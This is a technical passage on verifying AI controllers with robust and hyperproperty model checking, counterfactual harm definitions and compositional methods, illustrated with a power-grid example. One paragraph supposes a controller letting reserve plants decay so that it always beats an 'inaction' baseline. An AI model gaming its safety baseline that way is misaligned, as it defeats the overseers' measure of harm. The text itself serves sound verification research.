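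Two papers from 2013 closed the gap for re-chosen probabilities. Puggelli and colleagues used duality to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for PCTL formulas without time limits. It handles MDPs with several actions, and the sets of probabilities can be intervals, ellipsoids or sets defined by statistical likelihood. Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, obtained the same result for interval chains using a linear programme with one constraint for every corner of every set. They solved it without listing the constraints, because a small calculation in each state finds a violated constraint if there is one.

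With a time limit of k steps, the running time grows in proportion to k. Repeatedly squaring the transition table no longer reduces this time, because the table can change every hour.

These algorithms also work for some properties when the probabilities are fixed. Chen and colleagues proved that the bounds on the probability of ever reaching a set of states are the same whether the probabilities are fixed or can change. The probabilities that produce each bound can be chosen from the current state alone, so changing them between visits to a state doesn't widen the bounds. With a deadline, the bounds can differ, because the worst choice may depend on how many hours are left.

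Full PCTL formulas remain hard to check when the probabilities are fixed, because all the probability operators in a formula must refer to the same chain. Chen and colleagues showed that checking them is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. Whether that problem is in NP had been an open question since 1976.

### Unknowns that appear in several states

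The polynomial-time algorithms require rectangularity, which means that the environment's choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. Real equipment often violates this condition. Suppose a relay has an unknown sensitivity y between 0.1 and 0.2. In one state it trips needlessly with probability y, and in the next it misses a real fault with probability 0.3 − y. A blackout requires both errors, so its probability is y(0.3 − y).

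| Method | Highest blackout probability |
|---|---|
| Correct: one y for both states, every value considered | 0.0225 |
| A separate y for each state | 0.04 |
| One y for both states, only 0.1 and 0.2 tried | 0.02 |

The middle row shows the result from a rectangular model. This result is safe but too cautious, because it would reject a relay that meets a limit of 0.03. Checking only the ends of the range is dangerous, because it would wrongly accept the relay for a limit of 0.021. For sets without shared unknowns, a corner always gives a worst case, but here the worst value lies in the middle of the range.

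Models of this kind are called parametric Markov chains. The probability of reaching a state is a ratio of polynomials in the unknowns, and its degree can grow with the number of states that share those unknowns. A tool can compute this formula and then search for its maximum, but both steps come to require a lot of computation. Sen and colleagues had the same difficulty with fixed probabilities, where their constraints are nonlinear because they contain products of unknowns.

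Rectangularity doesn't make every question easy. To check a claim about all policies, a verifier can treat the controller and the environment as a single opponent trying to break the limit. In the search for a good policy, the controller tries to keep the limit while the environment tries to break it, so the problem becomes a game. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this difference for discounted rewards. Evaluating a given policy that picks a fixed action in each state takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a certain reward is in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs. Guaranteed safe AI mostly needs the easier calculation if an untrusted system proposes the policy and the verifier only evaluates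 it.

### Running times

Puggelli and colleagues tested their algorithm on a protocol in which several computers toss coins to agree on a value. They compared it with PRISM, a standard model checker, which they ran with exact probabilities, and with PARAM, which derives a formula in terms of the unknown parameters. Each had a one-hour time limit.

| States plus transitions | Bounded probabilities | PRISM, exact probabilities | PARAM, formula in the parameters |
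|---|---|---|---|
| 764 | 0.02 s | 0.01 s | 22.8 s |
| 2,604 | 0.1 s | 0.09 s | 657 s |
| 47,132 | 2.1 s | 196 s | over 1 hour |
| 1,262,688 | 1,341 s | 2,047 s | over 1 hour |
| 1,979,488 | 2,689 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 14,211,904 | over 1 hour | 1,860 s | over 1 hour |

The new algorithm sometimes runs faster than PRISM, even though it solves a harder problem, because PRISM's iterations converge slowly on some of these models. PARAM is far slower, but it computes more than the worst case, so the comparison mainly shows how much time computing only the worst case can save.

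According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), both PRISM and another model checker, Storm, now implement robust value iteration. Bahmani and colleagues checked LTL formulas on models of a drone and a space shuttle. The largest model had only 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions, because random disturbances could carry the drone from one state to many others. Formulas that combined several requirements took longest to check because their automata were larger.

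### How wide bounds change the verdict

Small uncertainties in probabilities can change which design is best. In the coin-tossing protocol, a parameter R sets how far the shared count must move before the computers decide. With four computers and fair coins, the guaranteed probability that they all settle on a particular value rises toward 0.5 as R increases. Puggelli and colleagues let one faulty computer toss heads with any probability between 0.495 and 0.505. The guaranteed probability soon began to fall as R increased, probably because a longer protocol gives the faulty computer more chances to interfere. With a range from 0.425 to 0.575, it quickly dropped to 0. An engineer who trusted the exact model would therefore choose a large R, which is the wrong choice if a coin might be slightly biased.

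The grid shows a similar dependence on time. In this table, the blackout probability in a strained hour is between 0.005 and 0.02, the recovery probability varies as shown, and the shutdown probability is the remainder.

| Recovery probability | Highest 24-hour blackout risk | Highest lifetime blackout risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 exactly | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
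| 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.041 | 1.00 |

A daily limit of 0.05 holds in every row, but a lifetime limit of 0.3 holds only in the first two. The recovery rate hardly matters over one day because the grid is strained for only about two hours, but over a lifetime it determines how many strained hours the grid goes through before stopping.

In the last row, recovery and blackout can use up all the probability, so a shutdown may be impossible. Bahmani and colleagues call a model "unstable" if a transition's probability can be either zero or positive. In a stable model, a program can determine which events are certain or impossible from the possible transitions alone, as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable one, the environment can remove transitions, so even these questions require solving a game, and LTL formulas need a more restrictive type of automaton. Engineers who can justify a small positive lower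 bound on the probability of shutdown therefore have an easier problem to solve and get a better guarantee.

### Where the bounds come from

Many bounds come from data. If an operator has recorded 10 blackouts in 1,000 strained hours, a standard 95% confidence interval for the blackout probability runs from about 0.005 to 0.018. With 100 blackouts in 10,000 strained hours, the interval narrows to about 0.008 to 0.012.

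All of a model's intervals must be right at once, and 95% confidence in each does not give 95% confidence in all of them. To be 95% confident in 14.9 million intervals together, engineers can allow each one an error probability of 0.05 divided by 14.9 million. By Hoeffding's inequality, this makes the intervals only about 2.3 times as wide for the same amount of data. The final claim then involves two probabilities, the blackout risk within the set and the 5% chance that the set excludes the true model.

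Separate intervals also discard information about how the probabilities in a row of the transition matrix vary together. Puggelli and colleagues therefore allow sets containing every distribution that makes the observed counts sufficiently likely. These sets are less cautious than the intervals derived from them.

Other bounds come from dividing a continuous system into cells. Each interval has to cover the transition probabilities from every point in its cell, so smaller cells give narrower intervals but more states. If the dynamics are also unknown, the bounds may rely on an assumed Lipschitz constant for the system, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption being correct.

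When an event has no useful records, the range for its probability has to come from experts. A program handles an expert's range exactly as it handles one estimated from data, but nobody can calculate the error rate of the expert's range. The specification should therefore record which bounds came from measurements and which from opinion.

### When the truth lies outside the set

Whatever bounds are chosen, the model may still be wrong in some other way. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a factor of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is an upper bound on the chance of model error at each of n steps. With hourly steps and an ε of 0.001, the factor falls from 0.976 over a day to about 0.00016 over a year (8,760 hours). For a yearly factor of 0.99, ε would have to be close to one in a million. A factor near 0 means that the proof gives almost no assurance about the year as a whole. It doesn't mean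 that harm is almost certain, since a grid can survive an hour that the model describes badly.

The formula also needs a stronger assumption than the footnote states. It is valid if the chance of an error at each step, given no error so far, is at most ε. Suppose instead that the model is certain to fail in exactly one of the next 1,000 hours, with every hour equally likely. The chance of an error in any given hour is 0.001, so the formula gives a confidence of 0.37, but the chance that the model stays right throughout is 0. The confidence can also be higher than the formula gives. If the only doubt is a 0.001 chance that the engineers got a permanent feature of the grid wrong, the confidence stays at 0.999 for any number of hours.

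A wider set can reduce ε but weakens the claim within the model. For the grid with a recovery rate of exactly 0.90, the 24-hour blackout risk is at most 0.038 within the set, and an ε of 0.001 adds at most 0.024 for errors outside it, for a total of 0.062. Suppose raising the upper limit on q from 0.02 to 0.03 cuts ε to 0.0001. The bound within the set then rises to 0.057, but the allowance for errors falls to 0.002, so the total is slightly lower, at 0.060. Engineers who report only the risk within the set have an incentive to make the set too small.

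Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the relevant parts of a world model be monitorable at run time. If a monitor caught 99% of errors early enough to shut the grid down safely, the chance of an uncaught error would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 an hour. The yearly factor would rise from 0.00016 to 0.92, and the grid would have about nine emergency shutdowns a year. This assumes that engineers can correct the model and restart the grid each time, and that the shutdown itself still works when the model is wrong.

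Whether a monitor can catch an error in the model in time depends on what evidence the error produces. A wrong recovery rate shows up fairly soon because every strained hour provides evidence about it. If the blackout probability in strained hours rose from 0.02 to 0.05, however, the most direct evidence would be additional blackouts. In the model, a normal grid also never blacks out without an hour of strain first. A single blackout without that hour would refute this, but only after the harm had happened. For rare and sudden failures, a monitor has to track warning signs such as overheating equipment, and the model needs states that connect those signs to the risk of a blackout.

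## Claims that compare runs: causing harm and doing worse than inaction

A controller can violate a limit on total risk because of blackouts that nobody could have prevented. It can also meet the limit while making the grid less safe than it would have been without the controller. Ammann's example specification deals with both problems by placing an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

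### Why one system is not enough

Suppose that when nobody intervenes, a strained grid still recovers with probability 0.90 but blacks out with probability 0.05 and shuts down with probability 0.05. Its 24-hour blackout risk is 0.096, compared with 0.019 with the controller. In a second region with better equipment, an unattended strained grid blacks out with probability only 0.005, so the 24-hour blackout risk without intervention is 0.0096. If the controlled grid follows the original table in both regions, the controller does better than inaction in the first region and worse in the second. A PCTL formula evaluated on the controlled grid cannot express this difference, because the Markov chain is the same in both regions and so the formula has the same truth value in both.

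Engineers could calculate the risk of inaction first and insert it as a constant, as in P≤0.096 [F≤24 blackout]. This works for one exact model, but the constant goes out of date when the model changes. They could also build a larger model that starts with a fair coin toss between the controlled grid and the unattended one, and label the two grids' blackouts differently. The linear inequalities between reachability probabilities can then express the comparison. PCTL still can't express it, because it compares probabilities only with fixed numbers.

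The definition of "relative to" must also say whether risks are compared by difference or by ratio. In the first region, the controller lowers the risk by 0.077, or to a fifth of its former value. For rare events, the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A controller that raises a risk from one in a million to ten in a million easily meets a limit of 0.001 on the increase, but it fails a requirement not to double the risk.

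"Doing nothing" is ambiguous too. If it means doing nothing from now on, and the baseline is recalculated every hour, a controller could let the reserve plants fall into disrepair until the grid couldn't run without the controller. Almost anything it did would then beat inaction. Comparing with a grid that never had the controller avoids this, but the model must predict a grid that nobody has observed for years. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) allows any default action or policy as the baseline, such as a placebo for a new drug or standard clinical practice for a medical decision. Whatever the baseline is, a controller that copies it always passes, so the specification needs a separate requirement to do useful work.

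### Two policies, or the same case twice

The comparison so far is interventional. It compares the probability of a blackout under one policy with the probability under another, and an ordinary MDP is enough to calculate both. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a blackout that happened under the controller would also have happened that day without it.

The difference appears with two medical treatments that each kill 10% of patients. The patients who die under the first treatment but would have survived under the second could make up anywhere from 0 to 10% of all patients. The table gives three possibilities, where U and V are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a patient's constitution.

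| Who dies under the first treatment | Who dies under the second | Share who die under the first but would survive under the second |
|---|---|---|
| U < 0.1 | U < 0.1 | 0 |
| U < 0.1 | V < 0.1 | 9% |
| U < 0.1 | U > 0.9 | 10% |

A trial can't tell these apart, however large it is, because each patient receives only one treatment and the death rate is 10% in every group. In general, if the death rates are p and r, the share lies between max(0, p − r) and min(p, 1 − r).

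Each row of the table is a structural causal model, in which a deterministic function sets each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. To answer a counterfactual question, a program finds the noise values that fit what happened, changes the action, and recalculates the outcome with the same noise. An MDP gives only outcome probabilities, so many structural models fit the same MDP.

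For the grid, this leaves a large gap. In the first region, the controller cuts the blackout risk from 0.096 to 0.019, but it might have caused all or none of the remaining blackouts, where causing one means that an unattended grid would have been fine that day. Richens and colleagues point out that an upper bound on harm can be calculated even when the structural model is unknown. Here that bound is 0.019, the controller's entire blackout risk, so a counterfactual limit would be at least as strict as an ordinary limit on blackouts.

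Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which it leaves a person worse off than the default action would have, counting cases where the person is not worse off as zero. The benefit is the expected amount by which the action leaves the person better off, with all other cases counted as zero. Benefit minus harm is therefore the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

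Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive.

| | Deaths | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second treatment has a harm of 0.1 if we assume that half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. If it killed only patients who would have died of the disease anyway, the death rates would be the same but the harm would be 0. A doctor who wants to avoid causing deaths has good reason to prefer the first treatment only if there is evidence that the second kills patients who would have recovered, as well as evidence for the death rates.

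Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the return by up to 20, add $10 to it with certainty, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. Cancelling removes all the risk, but it leaves Alice worse off than doing nothing whenever her return would have exceeded $80, which has a probability of 0.58. Multiplying by 20 harms her whenever the return is negative, which has a probability of 0.16, while adding $10 never harms her.

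*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) introduces PCFTL, a temporal logic with a single operator for interventions, counterfactuals and ordinary probabilities. The paper turns an MDP into a structural model by the Gumbel-Max method, which gives each possible next state a score (the logarithm of its probability plus random noise) and picks the state with the highest score. It checks formulas by sampling runs in small grid worlds, including runs of policies trained by deep reinforcement learning.

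The Gumbel-Max method gives every counterfactual question a definite answer, but the answer can come from the method instead of the evidence. Two treatments with equal death rates give a patient the same scores, so under this method nobody who died under one would ever have survived under the other. This is the first row of the table, but the MDP is equally consistent with the other two. A specification that uses PCFTL should therefore include a reason for sharing the noise in this way.

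Given a structural model, engineers don't strictly need a new logic. They can run the controlled and unattended grids side by side with the same noise, as one Markov chain with 4 × 4 = 16 states. If the model includes a clock, PCTL can then bound the probability that the controlled grid has blacked out by hour 24 and the unattended one hasn't. The hard part is justifying the use of the same noise for both grids.

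### The definition of harm in the 2024 framework

In Appendix A of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give a definition of harm that a specification could use. They take it in simplified form from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. It adds two things to a causal model: a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility, which represents what a person could normally expect. An event X = x that led to an outcome o caused harm if there are an alternative event X = x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

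- the utility of o is below the default utility, and
- X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than o′, and o′ has a higher utility than o.

In the appendix, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if o′ would have happened had x′ happened instead. Lawyers call this a but-for test. It fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose the controller opens a circuit breaker by mistake and blacks out a town, a second before lightning strikes the same line. The lightning would have blacked out the town anyway, so under this test the controller caused no harm.

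The full definition by Beckers and colleagues avoids this by letting other variables keep their actual values while the event changes. The model needs separate variables for "blackout through the breaker" and "blackout through lightning". The lightning variable is false because the line was already dead when the lightning struck. If that variable stays false and the breaker stays closed, the town keeps its power, so the controller did cause the blackout. Beckers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him.

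The simplification matters for AI systems. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. Under the but-for test, a system does not cause harm if its victims were about to suffer the same fate from another cause. Ammann's comparison with inaction has the same problem. It limits how much worse things turn out, which is sensible for a blackout limit, but it doesn't determine who is responsible.

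Withheld help is a different kind of hard case. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so this counts as harm if we compare only the two outcomes. Measuring harm against a default utility avoids this result, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. Refusing to tip a waiter has the same causal structure, but it counts as harm in the United States, where waiters can expect tips and the default is therefore higher, though it wouldn't in much of Europe.

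Whether a grid controller causes harm by failing to start a reserve plant also depends on the default utility. If the default is an uninterrupted supply, every avoidable blackout is a harm, but if it is whatever an unattended grid would deliver, leaving the plant off harms nobody. Setting the default utility therefore means deciding whether the controller has a duty to help.

Under the full definition, an action can also count as harm when it prevented something worse. Suppose an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary car and swerves into a fence, which injures its passenger, Bob, less than the collision would have. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the default utility is 1. The collision didn't happen, and the definition allows that fact to be held fixed while the swerve is removed. Bob is then unhurt, so the swerve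 counts as harm. To separate such cases, Beckers and colleagues define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have left the person worse off. The swerve isn't strict harm, because doing nothing would have led to the collision.

| Case | Simplified definition (2024) | Full definition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker opened just before lightning strikes | no harm | strict harm |
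| Swerve into the fence, where the only alternative was doing nothing | no harm | harm, but not strict harm |
| Golf clubs withheld, none expected | no harm | no harm |
| Tip withheld, tip expected | harm | strict harm |

Bob may object that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right, adding this third option to the model makes the swerve strictly harmful. The verdict therefore depends on both the utilities and which actions the modeller lists.

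### Objections to the definition

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Beckers and colleagues reply that many of the puzzles are familiar problems about causation, which causal models already handle. They accept that people will disagree about defaults, such as over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain causes harm, but they think it is a strength of their definition that it makes clear where people disagree. This is a good reply for a court, where the parties can argue about the default, but a specification has to fix the default in advance for every situation the system might meet. The definition gives no general method for choosing it.

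Beckers and colleagues also criticise the default action that Richens and colleagues use. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is 0 even though the medicine injured the patient. A default utility avoids this result. But a default action may suit a specification better, because we use a specification to judge a policy before anyone knows how a case will turn out. If an operator requires a controller to be no worse than established practice, a controller that follows that practice exactly meets the requirement.

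Richens and colleagues have a more general definition that handles cases like the lightning strike by tracing effects along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that nothing determines which paths to select, so a modeller can choose them to get the desired result. Their own definition gives a modeller less freedom to do this, although its results also depend on the choice of variables.

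Checking the definition can also take a lot of computation. Deciding whether an event caused harm is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which is complete for DP, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, because their models have few variables and a program can try every combination. That is reasonable for one car crash but not for a world model of a national grid. Their definition applies to one case in a known context, whereas a specification needs a probability, so an engineer would have to check every context and add up the probabilities of those with harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version a starting point and say it would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge" to use it in a complex world model.

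### Hyperproperties and HyperPCTL

Interventional comparisons don't need this machinery, and computer scientists have developed logics for them. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs is in the set. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) credits Clarkson and Schneider with the term "hyperproperty" for a set of acceptable sets of runs. Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all of its runs together. For example, showing that a program keeps a password secret requires comparing runs with different passwords and confirming that an outsider couldn't tell them apart.

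Probabilistic hyperproperties also take account of how likely the runs are. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extended PCTL with variables for starting states, so a formula can compare the probabilities of events in different runs, and can add, subtract and multiply them. With the controlled and unattended grids in one Markov chain, and the labels "controlled" and "idle" on their starting states, the requirement that the controller be no worse than inaction is

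∀s. ∀s′. (controlled(s) ∧ idle(s′)) ⇒ P(F≤24 blackout(s)) ≤ P(F≤24 blackout(s′)).

It holds in the first region, where the two sides are 0.019 and 0.096, and fails in the second. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that an extended version, HyperPCTL\*, can express everything PCTL\* can on Markov chains, and more.

HyperPCTL can also limit the ratio between two probabilities, which is useful for privacy. In a survey about illegal activity, each participant tosses a coin. After tails they answer truthfully, and after heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who took part in the activity answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't with probability 1/4. A formula can require that neither answer be more than three times as likely from one kind of participant as from the other, which limits how much an answer reveals.

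The variables in a HyperPCTL formula refer to independent copies of the chain, so the logic's formulas don't express counterfactual claims. For the two treatments, with independent copies, the share of patients who would die under the first and survive under the second is 9%. That is only one of the possible answers, and no evidence about real patients supports it.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour also propose a formula for causation, which requires an effect to be more likely when the cause is present than when it is absent. They acknowledge that two effects of a common cause can also satisfy this formula, and they add a condition to exclude such cases. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but both result from falling air pressure. Comparing two policies also avoids the problem, because a policy that forces the barometer down leaves the weather unchanged in any correct model.

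### What can be checked

A program can check any HyperPCTL formula on a finite Markov chain. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm builds a copy of the chain for each state variable and applies ordinary PCTL methods to the combination. The two grids together have 8 states, so a formula with two variables needs 64 combined states. A chain with 1,000 states needs a million combined states for two variables and a billion for three. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of variables.

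*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) adds variables for policies and proves that no algorithm can check every formula on MDPs. Checking becomes decidable if policies may use neither memory nor randomness. For formulas with one policy variable, it is then NP-complete if the formula must hold for some policy and coNP-complete if it must hold for every policy. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports that checking is also undecidable for a similar logic, PHL, and gives two approximate procedures. One over-approximates the possible behaviors by replacing several independent policies with a single combined policy, and the other under-approximates them by limiting the policies' memory.

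A policy may need both memory and randomness to meet a specification. Suppose a controller can either wait or move to a target, and the goal is to reach the target with probability exactly 0.5. If the controller always makes the same choice, the probability is 0 or 1. If it chooses at random every hour, the probability is 1, because it eventually moves. To get 0.5, it has to toss a coin once and remember the result.

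Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, found a large class of comparisons that programs can check for all policies, including those that use memory and randomness. The formulas in this class compare weighted sums of probabilities, such as the probabilities of reaching a target under two policies. Once the policies are fixed, a program can calculate each probability separately on the original MDP, so it never has to combine copies of the MDP. Ammann's comparison is in this class if the harm is a reachability event. The class excludes claims about what two runs do at the same moment, such as the claim that they always enter a certain state together.

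Small changes in a formula can make it much harder to check. A program can decide in polynomial time whether a single policy can reach the same target with equal probability from several starting states. If the formula instead requires certain pairs of these probabilities to differ by at least a fixed amount, the problem is NP-complete. Either probability in each pair may be the larger one, so there can be many combinations to try.

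Gerlach and colleagues tested a prototype on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour.

| Problem | Largest model solved | Time | Next size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a janitor | 8.0 million states | 48 s | ran out of memory at 27 million |
| Processes passing tokens in a ring | 2.1 million states | 2,082 s | timed out at 4.2 million |
| Timing attack on a secret | 1.4 million states | 560 s | timed out at 6.5 million |
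| Fair coin from biased bits | 159,603 states | 1,761 s | timed out at 249,503 |

On these four problems, two older tools for more general logics solved only much smaller models, the largest having 423 and 13,039 states. Both tools check only policies without memory or randomness, so they can miss violations. In seven small mazes, the requirement was that reaching a target be at least as likely from one starting point as from another. It failed in all seven when policies could use memory and randomness, but in four it held for every policy without them, so a tool that checked only those simpler policies would have wrongly passed these four mazes.

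For one given controller and an exact model, a program can calculate the two blackout probabilities separately and compare them, so none of this is necessary. The comparison becomes difficult when the probabilities are uncertain.

### One unknown in both runs

Suppose that doing nothing leads to a blackout with probability θ, and the evidence shows only that θ is between 0.02 and 0.20. The controller prevents a tenth of these blackouts, but with probability 0.001 it causes a blackout that would not otherwise have happened. Its blackout risk is therefore 0.9θ + 0.001.

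| | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with inaction | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Risk with the controller | 0.019 | 0.181 |
| Reduction in risk | 0.001 | 0.019 |

The controller is safer for every value of θ in the range, by between 0.001 and 0.019. But a verifier that calculates a separate range for each risk gets 0.02 to 0.20 for inaction and 0.019 to 0.181 for the controller. It then subtracts the lowest risk of inaction from the highest risk with the controller, giving a result that the controller could be worse by up to 0.161. That would require θ to be 0.20 with the controller and 0.02 without it.

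This mistake can't make a dangerous controller pass, but it makes the comparison almost useless. If the lowest value of θ is 0.02, the separate ranges would show that the controller is safer only if the highest value were at most 0.0211. Inserting a constant into a PCTL formula has the same effect, since only a limit of 0.02 or less would guarantee an improvement for every θ. The fast algorithms for interval models don't help either, because in a model that contains both grids they could use a different θ for each.

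The verifier should subtract the two risks before taking bounds. The reduction in risk is θ − (0.9θ + 0.001) = 0.1θ − 0.001, which rises with θ, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. The verdict would change at θ = 0.01, below which the controller causes more blackouts than it prevents.

This controller can still fail a counterfactual limit. It causes blackouts with probability 0.001 whatever θ is, which exceeds a limit of 0.0005 on blackouts that wouldn't have happened without it. Yet it prevents at least twice as many blackouts as it causes, and twenty times as many when θ is 0.20. An operator who cares only about the number of blackouts should accept the controller, but one who must answer for every blackout it causes may have reason to refuse.

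## Category-theoretic semantics: deriving claims about a system from its parts

A network of 20 substations has too many combined states for a program to list. Engineers would rather check each part of the network once and derive the verdict for the whole network from the results. It is difficult to decide what to record about each part, because two parts with identical records can behave differently in the same network if the records omit something that matters to the neighbouring parts. Category theory gives an exact condition for when a record contains enough information.

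### Interfaces, open systems and meanings

A category consists of objects and morphisms, and each morphism goes from one object to another. A morphism from A to B and a morphism from B to C combine into one from A to C. When we combine a chain of morphisms, the grouping doesn't affect the result. Every object also has an identity morphism, and combining another morphism with it leaves that morphism unchanged. Here the objects are interfaces, the morphisms are open systems (systems that others can connect to), and combining morphisms means wiring systems together. The identity morphisms are bare wires. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains the usual notation, string diagrams, which show each object as a wire and each morphism as a box.

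The power grid splits into two such boxes. The normal part has one entrance and one exit, which leads to the strained part. The strained part has one entrance and three exits. A run leaves it by recovery with probability 0.90, by shutdown with probability 0.09 and by blackout with probability 0.01.

A functor assigns a meaning to every object and every morphism in a way that preserves composition. If A ; B stands for A followed by B, a functor F must satisfy F(A ; B) = F(A) ; F(B), so the meanings of the parts are enough to calculate the meaning of the whole. For a Markov chain with entrances and exits, the meaning can be a table that gives, for each entrance, the probability of leaving by each exit. Connecting the exits of one chain to the entrances of the next then corresponds to multiplying their tables as matrices. For example, suppose a strained hour leads to shutdown with probability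 0.09, and engineers attach a restart procedure to the shutdown exit that works with probability 0.8. The probability that a strained hour leads to a restart is then 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072.

Recording only the blackout probability would not be enough. Two strained parts might each black out with probability 0.01, but recover with probabilities 0.90 and 0.50. If recovery leads back to strain, the first eventually blacks out with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.02.

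### Closing the loop

Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, give the rule for feeding an exit back to an entrance. The program adds the probability of leaving at once, after one trip round the loop, after two trips, and so on. In the grid, recovery leads to the normal part, which returns to strain with probability 1. The probability of an eventual blackout is therefore

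0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.90² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.90) = 0.1.

This is the familiar lifetime risk, but the calculation never combines the states of the two parts in one table. Even if the normal part had a million internal states, the calculation would need only one number from it, the probability of eventually passing to strain.

To compute expected costs, Watanabe and colleagues record an expected cost for each exit as well as its probability. This expected cost counts runs that leave by any other exit as 0. When one part follows another, the expected cost is the first part's probability times the second part's cost, plus the first part's cost times the second part's probability, summed over the connecting wires. If each hour in the grid example counts as 1, the total cost is the time until the grid stops. The normal part lasts 10 hours on average, so one trip through both parts contributes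 1 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11 hours for the blackout exit. Closing the loop gives 11 hours for blackout and 99 for shutdown, which add up to the 110 hours found earlier. PCTL's cost operator cannot be used here, because it gives an infinite total whenever a run might leave by a different exit.

The table of exit probabilities also can't be used to check deadlines, because it doesn't include when exits happen. A normal part that becomes strained after 1,000 hours on average has the same table as one that does so after 10 hours, because both become strained with probability 1. The lifetime risk is 0.1 in both cases, but the 24-hour risk is about 0.0002 in the first and 0.019 in the second. Checking a 24-hour limit would require a separate probability of leaving after each number of hours.

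A functor fixes how meanings combine, but it doesn't supply a threshold or an algorithm. Somebody still has to decide that a lifetime risk of 0.1 is too high. A program also has to calculate the table for each part. It can't add up infinitely many trips, so it solves linear equations, as ordinary model checking does.

### Model checkers built on string diagrams

In an MDP, a part's table depends on the policy. For example, the strained part has one table if the controller starts reserve plants and another if it disconnects customers. CompMDP, the program Watanabe and colleagues built in 2023, keeps a set of tables for each part. It combines every table of one part with every table of the next and discards any table if another is at least as good in every entry. It considers only policies that ignore the past, because a policy with memory could start reserve plants on one trip round the loop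 and disconnect customers on the next. This restriction does not lower the highest achievable expected reward, provided that every run ends with probability 1.

Their tests compared CompMDP with PRISM, which checks the whole model at once. Of the test models, *Packets* represents 50 batches of network traffic, *Patrol* a tour of rooms, floors and buildings, and *Wholesale* a chain of deliveries. Users can tell CompMDP to stop dividing a model at some level and hand the remaining pieces to PRISM.

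| Benchmark | States | Divided at every level | Divided at some levels | PRISM on the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, four versions | 250,000 | over 1,200 s | 1 to 3 s | 56 to 65 s |
| Patrol | 100 million | 22 s | 22 s | over 1,200 s |
| Wholesale | 50 million | over 1,200 s | 14 s | over 1,200 s |

The *Packets* results show that dividing a model too finely can be worse than not dividing it at all. Much of the gain also comes from solving identical parts only once. When the researchers made identical parts look different, CompMDP had to solve twice as many, and its time for one version of *Patrol* rose from 21 to 42 seconds. A real power network would benefit less, because no two substations are quite alike.

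The number of policies is a bigger obstacle. A part with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million policies even without memory, and it isn't clear in advance which ones the whole system will need. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one policy reaches a part's two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If the first exit always leads to the goal and the second leads there half the time, the first policy is better, reaching the goal with probability 0.40 against 0.35. If the second exit instead leads there only a tenth of the time, the other policy is better, with 0.31 against 0.24.

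Their algorithm therefore keeps only the best trade-offs between exits, which form a Pareto curve. It works up from the smallest parts:

1. For each part, give the exits various weights and find the policy with the highest weighted probability. Each result tightens an inner and an outer approximation of the curve.
2. Replace the part with a small MDP that has only its entrances, its exits, a dead end and one action for each corner of the approximate curve.
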